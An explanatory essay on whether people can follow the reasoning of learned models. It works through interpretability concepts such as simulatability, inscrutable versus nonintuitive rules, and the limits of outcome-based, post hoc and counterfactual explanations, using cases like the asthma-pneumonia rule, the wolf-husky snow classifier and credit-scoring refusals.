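# Whether people can follow the reasoning of learned models

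## What it means to follow a model's reasoning

A learned model is a computer program whose rules come from a training procedure that fits them to many examples, rather than from a programmer. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, email services use them to catch spam, and chatbots run on very large ones. Researchers have tried since the 1980s to make such programs explainable, and they still disagree about how far a person can follow what they do.

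Part of the disagreement is over what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term, and that they meant several different things by it. He especially doubted the common claim that linear models (which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results) are interpretable and large neural networks are not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models that researchers usually class as interpretable, still describes the concept as ill-defined.

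What counts as following a model's reasoning also depends on what the model is compared with. A doctor can explain a diagnosis, but her explanation is unlikely to describe what her brain did to reach it. Lipton points out that people are not transparent in any of the senses he defines. A plausible account after the fact might be enough if a model only has to be as open as a person, but requiring that every calculation be open to inspection is stricter than anything people ask of each other.

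### How a learned model gets its rules

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. It has records of past loans, and for each borrower the records hold some input variables (pieces of information such as income or existing debt) and the outcome. The simplest model has one input variable and one adjustable number, called a weight:

predicted risk = weight × debt ratio

The debt ratio is the share of a borrower's income spent on debt payments. Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say 0.2. The first borrower in the records spent half her income on debts, so the model's prediction for her is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. She defaulted, which the records code as 1. The prediction was too low by 0.90, so the squared error, a common measure of how wrong a prediction is, is 0.81. Calculus shows that raising the weight will reduce this error, and a typical small step raises the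 weight from 0.2 to 0.29. The prediction for her is now 0.145 and the squared error is about 0.73. The procedure then moves to the next borrower, and goes through the records repeatedly until the error stops falling.

Bigger models work the same way but have more weights. A neural network arranges them in layers. Each unit in a layer adds up its weighted inputs, puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Large language models have billions of weights.

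Training reduces a model's error and can produce any combination of weights that does so, even if a loan officer wouldn't recognise the resulting rule. Lipton gives an example from medical research, where the real aim may be to find causes of disease but the training objective is only to minimise error, which a model can do with correlations alone. Other requirements, such as a penalty on complexity, apply only if a developer chooses to add them.

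The people who build a model have no special access to its rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

People who complain that an algorithm is a "black box" may mean different things. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, distinguishes three problems. The first is secrecy, where a firm withholds its model to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many variables at once and reasoning on a human scale. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses illiteracy, but an expert with full access to the model still faces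 the mismatch.

Burrell illustrates the mismatch with two small programs, one of which is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of each pixel in a small picture and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Between the input and the output is a layer of units whose weights come from training. A person explaining how to tell an 8 from a 3 would talk about closed loops and open curves. Burrell looks at the patterns these units respond to and finds that they do not break the task into parts a person would pick out, such as a loop or a horizontal bar. These patterns are internal features, which the network computes on the way to its answer, and they have no ready names.

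The other program is a spam filter. It treats an email as a collection of words and ignores their order. Each word on a long list has a weight, which is positive if the word was more common in spam during training and negative if it was more common in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in the email. Burrell considers how this works on messages in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune held abroad. A reader recognizes the swindle from the appeal to greed, the urgency and the request for bank details. Nothing in the filter represents a swindle; it only sums weights, many of them attached to very ordinary words.

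These examples are hard to follow for different reasons. The parts of the digit network are hard to name. Every part of the spam filter has a plain label, and anyone with a pencil could do the addition for a short email, but the sum has no connection to the reason a person would give for throwing the message away.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, revised Burrell's list. They argue that secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to machine learning, since a committee of bankers can also hide its criteria. Learned models stand apart because of two other properties, which earlier writers had tended to conflate.

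A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that in practice a person cannot make sense of them by inspecting them. A model can be inscrutable even when its rules are public and the reader is an expert.

A model is *nonintuitive* when it relies on relationships that people can state but cannot make sense of. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they most often eat for breakfast. The rule "show boots to people who eat pears" is simple, but it is hard to see why it would work.

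They chose the odd word "nonintuitive" on purpose. A *counterintuitive* result is the opposite of what one expected, as it would be if a lender gave worse scores to people with higher incomes. An *unintuitive* result, as they use the word, is one that a person would not have guessed but easily understands once somebody explains it. A first-time applicant might be surprised that people who have never borrowed can have more trouble getting a loan than people with a few old debts, until she hears that the lender has no record of her repaying anything. The pears and boots example is nonintuitive because people have no expectation to overturn and no explanation to draw on, so they cannot even begin to reason about it intuitively.

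### What makes a model hard to run in one's head

Complexity sounds like a matter of counting rules, but Selbst and Barocas tie it to four mathematical properties.

- **Linearity.** In a linear model the output changes at a steady rate: each extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points to a credit score, whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $90,000. Anyone can extrapolate from that. Nonlinear relationships defeat people even when the formula is short. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every day passes 500 million on day 30.
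- **Monotonicity.** A monotonic relationship only ever goes one way, so if 2 missed payments cost an applicant points, 3 never cost her fewer. Without it the output can rise and fall as the input climbs, and knowing the direction at one place is no help at another.
- **Continuity.** In a continuous model, small changes in the input make small changes in the output. In a discontinuous one an income of $29,999 might earn 40 points and an income of $30,000 might earn 55.
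- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables the model considers. Three variables form 3 pairs that might interact, and 300 variables form 44,850. People can picture a graph with two or three axes and no more.

These worries arise in practice and are older than machine learning. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real lender's scoring system around 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and from there to nearly three and a half years they got 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. The rule is nonlinear and not monotonic, and it has jumps, such as the nine-point drop at six months. It is short enough to memorize, but it is still hard to say why someone who has just moved in should be a better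 risk than someone who has been there for three years.

All four properties matter because they affect how easily a person can work out in their head what the model will do. Lipton calls this *simulatability*. In its strict form, a person can take the input and the model's weights and go through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. Selbst and Barocas also allow for a partial form, in which the person knows how some of the inputs affect the output but could not compute all of it. They admit that simulatability is a rather limited idea of understanding, because someone can simulate a model perfectly without knowing why it works that way. But they treat it as the least that any richer idea would require, and they call a model inscrutable once it is too complex for people to simulate.

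Lipton accepts that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of the human mind keep the room for argument within a few orders of magnitude. The harder problem is that a very large model can take little work to apply to a single case. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A full tree that is twenty questions deep has over a million end points, but each applicant answers only twenty questions. A clerk could process an applicant's file in minutes, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. You can therefore tell very little from a model's type about whether people can follow its reasoning. Lipton thinks a huge linear model or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

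There is also no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an earlier study that measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the actual output. The paper's own survey showed people a formula and asked multiple-choice questions about the result. It also asked how the formula would behave as one variable moved within an interval, which is close to what Selbst and Barocas mean by partial simulation. People may do well on one kind of question and badly on another, so a claim that a model is "simulatable" means little unless readers know which kind the researchers asked.

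### One refusal, two models

Imagine that a lender turns a woman down for a loan, and that either of two models might lie behind the refusal.

The first model uses 300 input variables, all of them respectable: income, years in the job, missed payments and so on. It has a weight for each variable and another for each pair, since the effect of a missed payment may depend on whether the applicant had just changed jobs. That makes 45,150 weights. The lender hides nothing and prints them all. Each step is school arithmetic, but at one weighted term per second the woman would need about twelve and a half hours to check her own score, and by the end she would know very little about what the model does with anyone else. This model is inscrutable. (The lender could send her a short list of the main reasons for her refusal, but the list would not be the rule.)

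The second model is one line long. It approves applicants who use a web browser they installed themselves and refuses those who use the one that came with their computer. She can check that in a second, and she can work out the decision for any of her neighbours if she knows where their browser came from. But she can't see from the model why a browser would have anything to do with repaying a loan.

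The two cases show that "following" a model can mean two things. A person follows a model *logically* if they can check that each step or rule leads to the next, or to the output. They follow it *intuitively* if they can see why the steps or rules make sense and can use that understanding to anticipate new cases. Simulatability concerns logical following, and the woman follows the browser rule completely in this sense.

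Suppose she applied on a work laptop, where her employer had installed the browser. Under the rule as written, the bank would refuse her. She still couldn't tell whether that was a mistake, because she doesn't know what the browser is supposed to indicate about her. She could tell if the rule were about missed payments. If the bank's own computer had failed and delayed her transfer, both she and the loan officer would see at once that the missed payment shouldn't count against her, even though the rule included no such exception.

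The browser example resembles a real case. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study, which they take from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, in which employees who had installed a browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The explanation from the chief analytics officer of the company involved was that installing a browser shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. That may be right, but it is about as easy to argue that a person who won't put up with the default browser won't put up with a dull job either, which would predict the reverse. So no one can tell for certain that a rule is nonintuitive just by reading it. That depends on whether anyone can think of an explanation for the rule, which is much easier than finding out whether the explanation is true.

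A person may follow the 300-variable model somewhat in the intuitive sense but hardly at all in the logical sense. A loan officer who has watched its scores for years may sense that a recent missed payment hurts an applicant, and she will often be right. But she could not verify a single score by hand, and she would have no warning if some combination of other variables cancelled or reversed the missed payment's effect.

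## Why a clear description of a model may still make no sense

The woman in the browser example knew the lender's whole rule and still couldn't tell whether it was a good one. Selbst and Barocas think this will happen often, and that most of the lawyers and computer scientists who call for explainable models have not reckoned with it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who explains a model describes its rules, or the inputs that mattered most in one case.
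2. People then use intuition to judge whether those rules are sound and fair.
3. Firms and researchers prize machine learning for finding patterns that defy intuition.
4. A description of the rules therefore cannot, on its own, justify decisions that rest on such patterns.

For any rule in a model, good or bad, the only reason the model contains is that the pattern was in the training data.

People rarely notice when they use intuition to make sense of an explanation. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her over three missed payments, nobody has to add that people who missed payments before tend to miss them again. She supplies that link herself, so quickly that it seems to have been part of the explanation. Social scientists use intuition deliberately when they assess face validity, which is whether a measure seems credible because it fits what people already know about the subject.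 In 2011 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to have experts "check the intuition behind the outcomes" of their models. Such a check can cover both whether a pattern is real and whether it is acceptable to act on it, and Selbst and Barocas argue that intuition plays the same role in both judgements.

They offer less support for the claim about what machine learning is prized for. They concede that the credit models of their day mostly used inputs with an obvious link to repayment, such as past payments. A model can still combine such inputs in ways nobody would have guessed. They explain what goes wrong when a rule is nonintuitive, but they do not try to count how many of the rules in real use are nonintuitive.

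Selbst and Barocas's argument also doesn't challenge some reasons for wanting explanations. Many people find it degrading to be subject to a decision that nobody will account for, even if the decision is right. Others want to know what to change before they apply again. An explanation may satisfy both groups. Selbst and Barocas dispute the belief that anyone who can inspect a model can see whether it is justified. They still think description has some use, since people can't have intuitions about a model they can't inspect at all.

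### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

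The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die reflected a real pattern in the records, but it looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment there brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping asthmatic patients alive.

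Selbst and Barocas see this as a case where intuition works well. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that the rule is wrong, and a doctor can work out how it got into the model. They contrast it with an imaginary case in which the model had given weight to skin cancer instead. Skin cancer has no familiar connection with pneumonia, so a doctor would have no good reason to reject the rule and no explanation to support it. They call the asthma rule counterintuitive and the skin-cancer rule nonintuitive.

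The imaginary case is not clear-cut, because a doctor could easily stretch the explanations for cancer in general to cover skin cancer. The real data included cancer as a yes-or-no input, and it raised the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues had two explanations for this: cancer drugs can suppress the immune system, and patients in the last stages are often bedridden.

The original paper supports the main points of the asthma story, but Selbst and Barocas get some details wrong. They write that asthmatic patients came to hospital earlier because they monitored their breathing, but the page they cite covers only direct admission to intensive care and the treatment there. They also credit the 2015 researchers with discovering the asthma rule, although the rule-based system had produced it about twenty years earlier. Nobody saw the rule inside the neural networks. The researchers assumed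 that the networks had learned it too, and they knew ways to fix it, but they gave up the networks because they couldn't see what else might need fixing. For instance, if pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model made of 56 graphs. Most graphs show how a single input raises or lowers a patient's risk, and a few do this for a pair of inputs. The model adds up these effects. A doctor can read any graph, and can delete or redraw one that looks wrong. The model was slightly more accurate than the others they tried on this dataset, and it contained the asthma rule again.

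The model had other oddities, which test the argument better than the skin-cancer rule does because real researchers had to decide what to do about them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit the two graphs if further investigation confirmed this. The heart-rate graph was flat between rates of 40 and 120. The researchers checked and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because whoever prepared the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

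The graph for age was harder to explain. Risk rose with age, as expected, but it jumped at 67 and again at 86. The researchers thought the first jump might reflect retirement at around 65, which could change how active people were or what health insurance they had. They were less sure about the second. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or the jump might be an accident of the model. They proposed training the model on another sample of patients to see whether the jump persisted.

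Intuition was more useful here than Selbst and Barocas might lead readers to expect. It led the researchers to re-examine the heart-rate graph, and they learned something new about their data. But for the jump at 86, intuition suggested two competing explanations and no way to choose between them. The researchers could use another sample to check whether the jump was real, but they still wouldn't know why 86-year-olds were at greater risk.

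### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behavior on similar inputs. In a photograph, LIME highlights the parts that counted most toward the prediction.

According to Selbst and Barocas, researchers applied LIME to a deep-learning model that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it was relying on snow in the background. They think the example is famous because it fits intuition so well. Everyone recognises snow, knows that it isn't part of a wolf, and can explain the mistake by saying that wolves are more likely than huskies to be found in snowy places, though Selbst and Barocas add that this explanation may not be true.

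Ribeiro and colleagues built a fault into their classifier of wolves and huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they trained a simple model on features that an existing neural network had computed from the photographs. They say they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether people would notice. The classifier relied on snow because the researchers had chosen the photographs that way. Nobody could have learned this from a description of the classifier or from knowledge of wolves.

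The real history supports Selbst and Barocas's argument better than the version they tell, because a plausible story came to mind at once and was false. They admit in a footnote that, while writing, they disagreed about which of the two animals had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged from the written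 answers whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, and the students already knew that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns. But no group of students looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped the students separate good classifiers from bad ones or would have made them more suspicious of any classifier. The fault was also easy to find, since snow has a name and plainly has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf.

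### What to do with a strange rule

People who judge a model's rules by intuition also need a policy for the rules they can't judge that way, and Selbst and Barocas find two. Technical researchers tend to remove rules that are plainly wrong and keep the rest. Under this policy, the chest-pain graph stays in the pneumonia model until someone shows that it is misleading. Some writers on discrimination law would instead reject a strange rule unless someone can give a sensible explanation for it.

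In an article that Selbst and Barocas discuss, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model ranks job applicants by their taste in music. Musical taste predicts job performance, but it also correlates with membership in a class protected by discrimination law, such as a race or sex, and job performance differs between the classes too. Musical taste may reflect something that matters for the work, or the model may be using it as a stand-in for class membership. If the employer cannot explain why musical taste should matter, Grimmelmann and Westreich would have a court presume that it is a stand-in unless the employer proves otherwise.

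Pauline Kim applies similar reasoning to the finding that employees who installed their own browser stayed longer in their jobs. Either some unobserved trait explains the link or it is a coincidence. Her test is whether anyone can tell a convincing story about the link. If nobody can, and a model that uses it disadvantages a protected class, she would make the model illegal.

Selbst and Barocas object that a trait nobody has thought of might affect both musical taste and job performance without having anything to do with class. The lack of a story shows only that nobody has come up with one yet. Having a story also proves little, since the firm in the browser study had one that might or might not be right, and the snow story was false.

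Some evidence supports the strict policy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94% right on messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects, because it was relying on things like authors' names and message headers. They then showed explanations to people recruited online who had no training in machine learning, and asked them to mark words for deletion. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes of work per final classifier. The retrained classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen, so the workers' sense of what belonged in a discussion of religion was a good guide to which words to delete.

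The evidence on the other side comes from predictions about people. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reports several studies in which people did worse than a formula even when they could see its prediction. They overruled it because they thought they knew more about the case, and they were wrong more often than not. Judging what belongs in a forecast of who will quit a job is harder than judging whether a person's name belongs in an argument about God, which almost anyone can do, so intuition probably deserves less weight in such forecasts.

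The choice also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A hospital that keeps a false rule may send home a patient who needed a bed, while one that discards a true rule may keep someone in unnecessarily. As Selbst and Barocas describe them, the legal proposals concern models that disadvantage a protected class, so they would not ban strange rules everywhere. They also make the employer responsible for finding an explanation, which seems fair because the employer has the model and the data, even if it sometimes fails to find an explanation that exists.

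### Causes can be strange too

Selbst and Barocas think the browser rule bothers people because it relies on a correlation that fits no familiar causal story. They reject the common view that the problem is correlation itself. On that view, the rule is troubling because browsers don't cause loyalty, and models would make sense if they relied on causes alone. But familiar stories can be false, and real causes are often messy. Whether someone quits on a particular day might depend on her mood, how she slept, what she ate and a careful comparison of salaries. A model that captured all of that correctly would be very hard to make sense of. Medicine has many simpler examples, since a trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how.

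A rule can also make sense without being causal. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. The rule is easy to understand, because people with higher incomes tend to have better clothes. But buying a suit does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan, and applicants who heard about the rule could exploit it.

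In the asthma case, if Caruana and colleagues are right about the intensive care, asthma did lower the death rate in those hospitals, because it got patients better treatment. A causal model of those hospitals could therefore have correctly included a link from asthma to survival. But the hospitals needed to know how asthmatic patients would do if doctors sent them home.

Selbst and Barocas say that the only advantage of causal models would be more reliable predictions. But causal models can offer more than accuracy on past records. One that included treatment would have let researchers ask what happens when treatment changes, and the mistake in this case was about that question. Selbst and Barocas are still right that such a model need not be intuitive.

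### Asking the developers

If a model's rules don't make sense on their own, Selbst and Barocas suggest asking the people who made the model why the rules are what they are. They want developers to document their choices as they go. Nobody could read these choices off the model's weights. Their example is credit scoring. A lender might want to avoid defaults, make the largest profit or reach people whom other lenders ignore, and its aim affects what it trains the model to predict. It also has to decide which data to collect, which to leave out because of cost or privacy, and what to do with the scores. One lender might refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer who knows the members.

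The developers could publish the record, including the options they rejected and why, much as US agencies do in environmental impact statements before they build something. Or they could keep it private until a court or an auditor asked for it.

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit against a lender whose model uses social-media data that reliably predict default, although nobody can say why. Black applicants do worse under the model, and some of them sue. If the law required an intuitive link, their lawyer would ask the engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. She would answer that the two were correlated, and the lender would lose. If her team had documented its work, she might be able to show that it had tested the model with and without the social-media data, and that including the data made the racial gap smaller. In that case, a ban on unintuitive inputs would have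 kept the larger gap. Or her records might show that more intuitive inputs would have worked as well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas are less sure how far a court should accept that excuse.

Documentation would have fully explained the snow rule, since one line about how the researchers chose the photographs is enough. It might have helped with pneumonia, if someone had noted which patients went straight to intensive care. It would do much less for the browser rule. Even if a firm recorded exactly how it collected its data and why it used them, it would be no clearer why people who install browsers stay in their jobs.

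Selbst and Barocas accept that neither intuition nor documentation will help people make sense of some models. Documentation also has a practical weakness, because the developers who write it know that a hostile lawyer may read it one day. Lawyers can question the developers under oath, but they have to know what to ask.

### Does good engineering make the problem go away?

Kroll thinks that calling a system inscrutable is a category error. People build a system for a purpose, and before they release it, somebody decides that it is fit for that purpose. That person must have had reasons, and others can demand to hear them, study what the designers intended, and test what the system does. Kroll would call it malpractice for a firm to train a model on whatever data it has without considering what the model is supposed to capture. In his view, people who describe such systems as mysterious are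 making excuses for whoever controls them. He points out that aviation systems are also very complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety.

He disagrees with Selbst and Barocas less than his title suggests. He grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, which is most of what Selbst and Barocas mean by inscrutable. His remedy, that developers should disclose their assumptions and choices, is close to theirs. They still disagree about whether testing can replace reading the rules.

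The pneumonia project suggests that good test results can't always show whether a model is safe to use. The neural networks had the best test results of any model. But researchers usually test a model on patients from the same records they used for training, so asthmatic patients in the test group would have had the same intensive care as those in the training group. A model that wrongly rated them as safe to send home would have scored well. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) makes the point with a hypothetical model that has excellent accuracy on data from a million patients, and says that a human expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it.

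Kroll, who asks for experiments and attention to causes, could reply that this was a poor test and that a better one would have measured how asthmatic patients do without intensive care. But somebody has to think of asthma first, and the researchers in this project thought of it because they had read the rule. His clothing example has the same difficulty. He says that careful evaluators should reject the credit model, and they would, because they already know that clothes don't cause people to repay loans, but they would have no such knowledge about the browser rule.

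The comparison with aviation is also limited. Engineers can specify in advance how a plane's control surfaces must respond when a pilot moves a control, and then test for that response. A lender needs a learned model because it can't specify in advance which applicants will repay.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

People are not transparent either, so critics may be demanding an openness from machines that they would never ask of a judge or a loan officer. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sorts systems by how well a trained expert can follow their operations, and puts people in the same group as deep neural networks. Yet people explain their decisions to each other all the time. We might hear that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to help him reform. That explanation mentions only her beliefs and desires. Zerilli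 argues that an explanation of a machine's decision will often be good enough for judging whether the decision was justified, provided it has roughly this form and lets people keep track of how the system behaves.

This is a fair complaint against anyone who would forbid a model until someone has accounted for every weight in it. It doesn't do much to answer Selbst and Barocas, whose problem arises even when everybody knows the rule. Suppose we put the browser rule in the form Zerilli recommends: the system aimed to select people who would stay, and it took an installed browser as a sign that they would. This explanation predicts every decision the system will make, but it doesn't help us judge whether a browser is a good sign. The judge's explanation works because people already understand why remorse might matter in sentencing.

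A human manager who hired people based on their web browsers would have to answer the same question. In the 1970s, US courts were already asking employers to show that their hiring tests had a "manifest relationship" to the job. Selbst and Barocas trace the demand for intuitive models back to that requirement, which critics later extended from employers' tests to learned models.

### Not knowing how a model learned

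Asking why a model has the rules it has can also mean asking how training produced them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. *Prediction opacity* is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has encoded. *Learning opacity* is not understanding how the network's weights developed during training. Designers can lack this understanding even though they have full access to the training process. For example, researchers are still trying to explain why some networks memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly start to do well on new ones.

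Stein and Raidl compare a network in training to the complex systems that natural scientists study. Both can be sensitive to where they start, as a ball placed on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side depending on a tiny difference in its position. The loan model with a single weight would end up at about the same value whether training began at 0.2 or 0.9, but a network with many weights can end up somewhere quite different after a small change at the start. Training is also hard to follow because each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and because the result depends on the particular training data. Stein and Raidl argue that removing these features would fundamentally change the method, so some of the opacity may be impossible to get rid of. Their argument is conceptual and rests on the analogy with natural systems. They don't estimate how much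 opacity would remain after more research.

If they are right, even complete documentation may not explain a network. Developers could record the training data, the starting weights and every setting, and with enough care repeat the training and get the same network, but they might still have no idea why it turned out as it did.

People can sometimes explain a rule from the data, without tracing how any weight changed. The asthma rule arose because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients differently, and the snow rule arose because of the choice of photographs. Nobody had such an explanation for the jump in risk at 86. Caruana and colleagues proposed training on other patients, which could show whether the jump was an accident. If it kept appearing, someone would have to find out what was happening to 86-year-olds in the hospitals.

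## What each kind of explanation leaves out

People need some description of a model's rules before they can judge it, whether they judge by intuition or by its developers' records. A printout of the 300-variable model's weights would be too long to be useful, so anyone who explains a model that size has to leave something out.

Selbst and Barocas sort explanations into two kinds. A *logic-based explanation*, such as the printed weights, describes the rules that a model applies to every case. An *outcome-based explanation*, such as a letter that gives three missed payments as the reason for a refusal, gives the main facts behind one decision without stating the rules.

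### A refusal with eight causes

Selbst and Barocas borrow a hypothetical case from the scholar Winnie Taylor. A scoring system adds up points for eight factors, and a loan applicant falls one point short. All eight factors have an equal claim to be the "principal reason" for the refusal, because a slightly better result on any of them would have got him the loan.

The same trouble arises when an applicant falls far short of the cutoff. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 700 points, deducts points for eight faults, and lends to anyone with at least 640 left. A man loses 13 points each for high debts, missed payments, a short credit history and a short time in his job. He loses another 12 each for renting, a recent move, several recent credit applications and having no savings account. He loses 100 points in total, so he scores 600 and the lender refuses him.

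The lender sends him a letter with four reasons. If the lender picks the four largest deductions, the letter accounts for 52 of the 100 points. The four it omits are each only one point smaller, and they account for the other 48.

Everything in the letter is true, but the four reasons it gives would not have been enough to refuse him. It takes five of the eight deductions, no matter which, to bring an applicant below 640. His neighbour has the same four faults and no others, so she loses 52 points, scores 648 and gets a loan. If he had shown her his letter, she would have expected a refusal and might never have applied.

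The letter works better as advice. He needs 40 points back, and clearing the four faults it lists would give him 52. But clearing any four of the eight faults would be enough, and there are 70 ways to choose them. A man who can't do anything about his short credit history would want to know that he could open a savings account instead.

The lender could tell him all eight factors, the points for each and the pass mark. Selbst and Barocas think this kind of account would be much more useful to an applicant than a list of principal reasons, and for a sum of eight numbers it probably would be. He would still have to keep track of eight factors, though. The description is also only this short because each factor always takes off the same number of points. If renting took off fewer points for people under 30, and debts mattered less after ten years in a job, the lender would have to add a line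 for each exception. A description of the 300-variable model would need tens of thousands of lines.

Lenders have the most cause to want a short list of reasons when a model uses very many inputs. Selbst and Barocas point out that short lists also work worst for these models, since each input may contribute only a little.

### Simplified copies

Researchers can shorten a logic-based explanation by describing a simpler model instead. They can run a complex model on many cases, record its answers, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. The tree is a *post hoc explanation*, meaning a separate method produces it after the original model is trained.

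Training a small tree to copy a complex model often works better than training it on the original data. The usual procedure for growing a tree picks the best question at each point and never revises earlier choices, so it can miss relationships that a more complex method would find. Once the complex model has found them, a small tree can sometimes express them. Selbst and Barocas report that such copies frequently perform far better than simple methods alone, even when they are less accurate than the complex model.

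*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For a copy, an obvious measure is how often it gives the same answer as the original, but a high figure can be misleading. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants and a copy agrees with it on 950. If all 50 disagreements are among the refused applicants, the copy is wrong about half the refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained. If the copy is a decision tree, a larger one would usually agree more often, but a tree that closely matched a neural network might have too many branches for anyone to read.

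Other methods, including LIME, try to explain only one decision. Many of them change one input while holding the others constant and measure how much the output changes. A crude version would fail on the man with eight deductions. Restoring any one of them leaves his score at 612 or 613, so measuring only the final decision would suggest that none of them mattered. Measuring the score instead would reveal eight causes of almost equal size, and the lender would still have to decide which to mention.

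People tend to treat the reasons for one decision as a general rule, but Selbst and Barocas warn that even when two applicants look alike to a person, a complex model may decide their cases for quite different reasons.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) reject post hoc explanations as a basis for legal rights. They object that such an explanation is only one of several that would fit the decision, and that it may not give the reasons that actually produced it. They conclude that it can't reliably help people plan or judge whether blame is warranted. The worry about actual reasons applies to any method that works with a copy of the model. But there can be several explanations to choose from even without a post hoc method. In the example with eight deductions, the lender takes the reasons directly from its own model and still has 70 lists of four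 to choose from.

### "Had your income been higher"

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result, for example that the lender would have approved an applicant if her income had been $5,000 higher. It is short, gives her something to aim for, and doesn't require describing the inside of the model.

Such a statement can be true of the model and still be poor advice. An applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, but she would then lose 13 points for her short time in the new one. The model treats income and time in the job as separate inputs, but changing jobs would affect both. The statement also applies only to someone in her circumstances, and a person with different debts might need a raise twice as large, or none.

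Sliders let people try many counterfactuals themselves. A simulator on the website Credit Karma starts from a person's own credit record and shows how her score would change if she opened a new card or took out another loan. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has proposed tools that would let people move several inputs at once, from any starting point, to get a sense of how they interact.

Selbst and Barocas think these tools can teach people a lot about simple models. They worry that users of a complex model will settle on the simplest rule that fits the few settings they have tried, and feel that they understand the model. This could easily happen with the real lender's rule about time at an address. Someone who moved a slider from three months to one year, and then to two, would see her score fall each time and probably conclude that staying put is bad for credit. She would have to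 try eight years to see the score fully recover.

### How hard it is to find a short reason

A computer could search for the best short reason so that nobody has to guess. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, review what mathematicians have proved about that search. In the framework they use, an explanation of one decision is a small set of inputs, and its quality has a precise definition:

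relevance of a set = the probability that the model gives the same answer when the inputs in the set keep their values and all the others vary at random

A set with a relevance of 1 guarantees the decision. For the man with eight deductions, any five of them have a relevance of 1, but no four do. A complete reason for his refusal must therefore include five deductions, one more than his letter listed.

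The shortest complete reason is easy to find in this example because the lender can sort the deductions by size and add them up until they are enough. A model with many interactions has no such shortcut. With 300 inputs there are about 19.6 billion sets of five, and for each set someone would have to check whether any combination of values for the other 295 inputs could reverse the decision.

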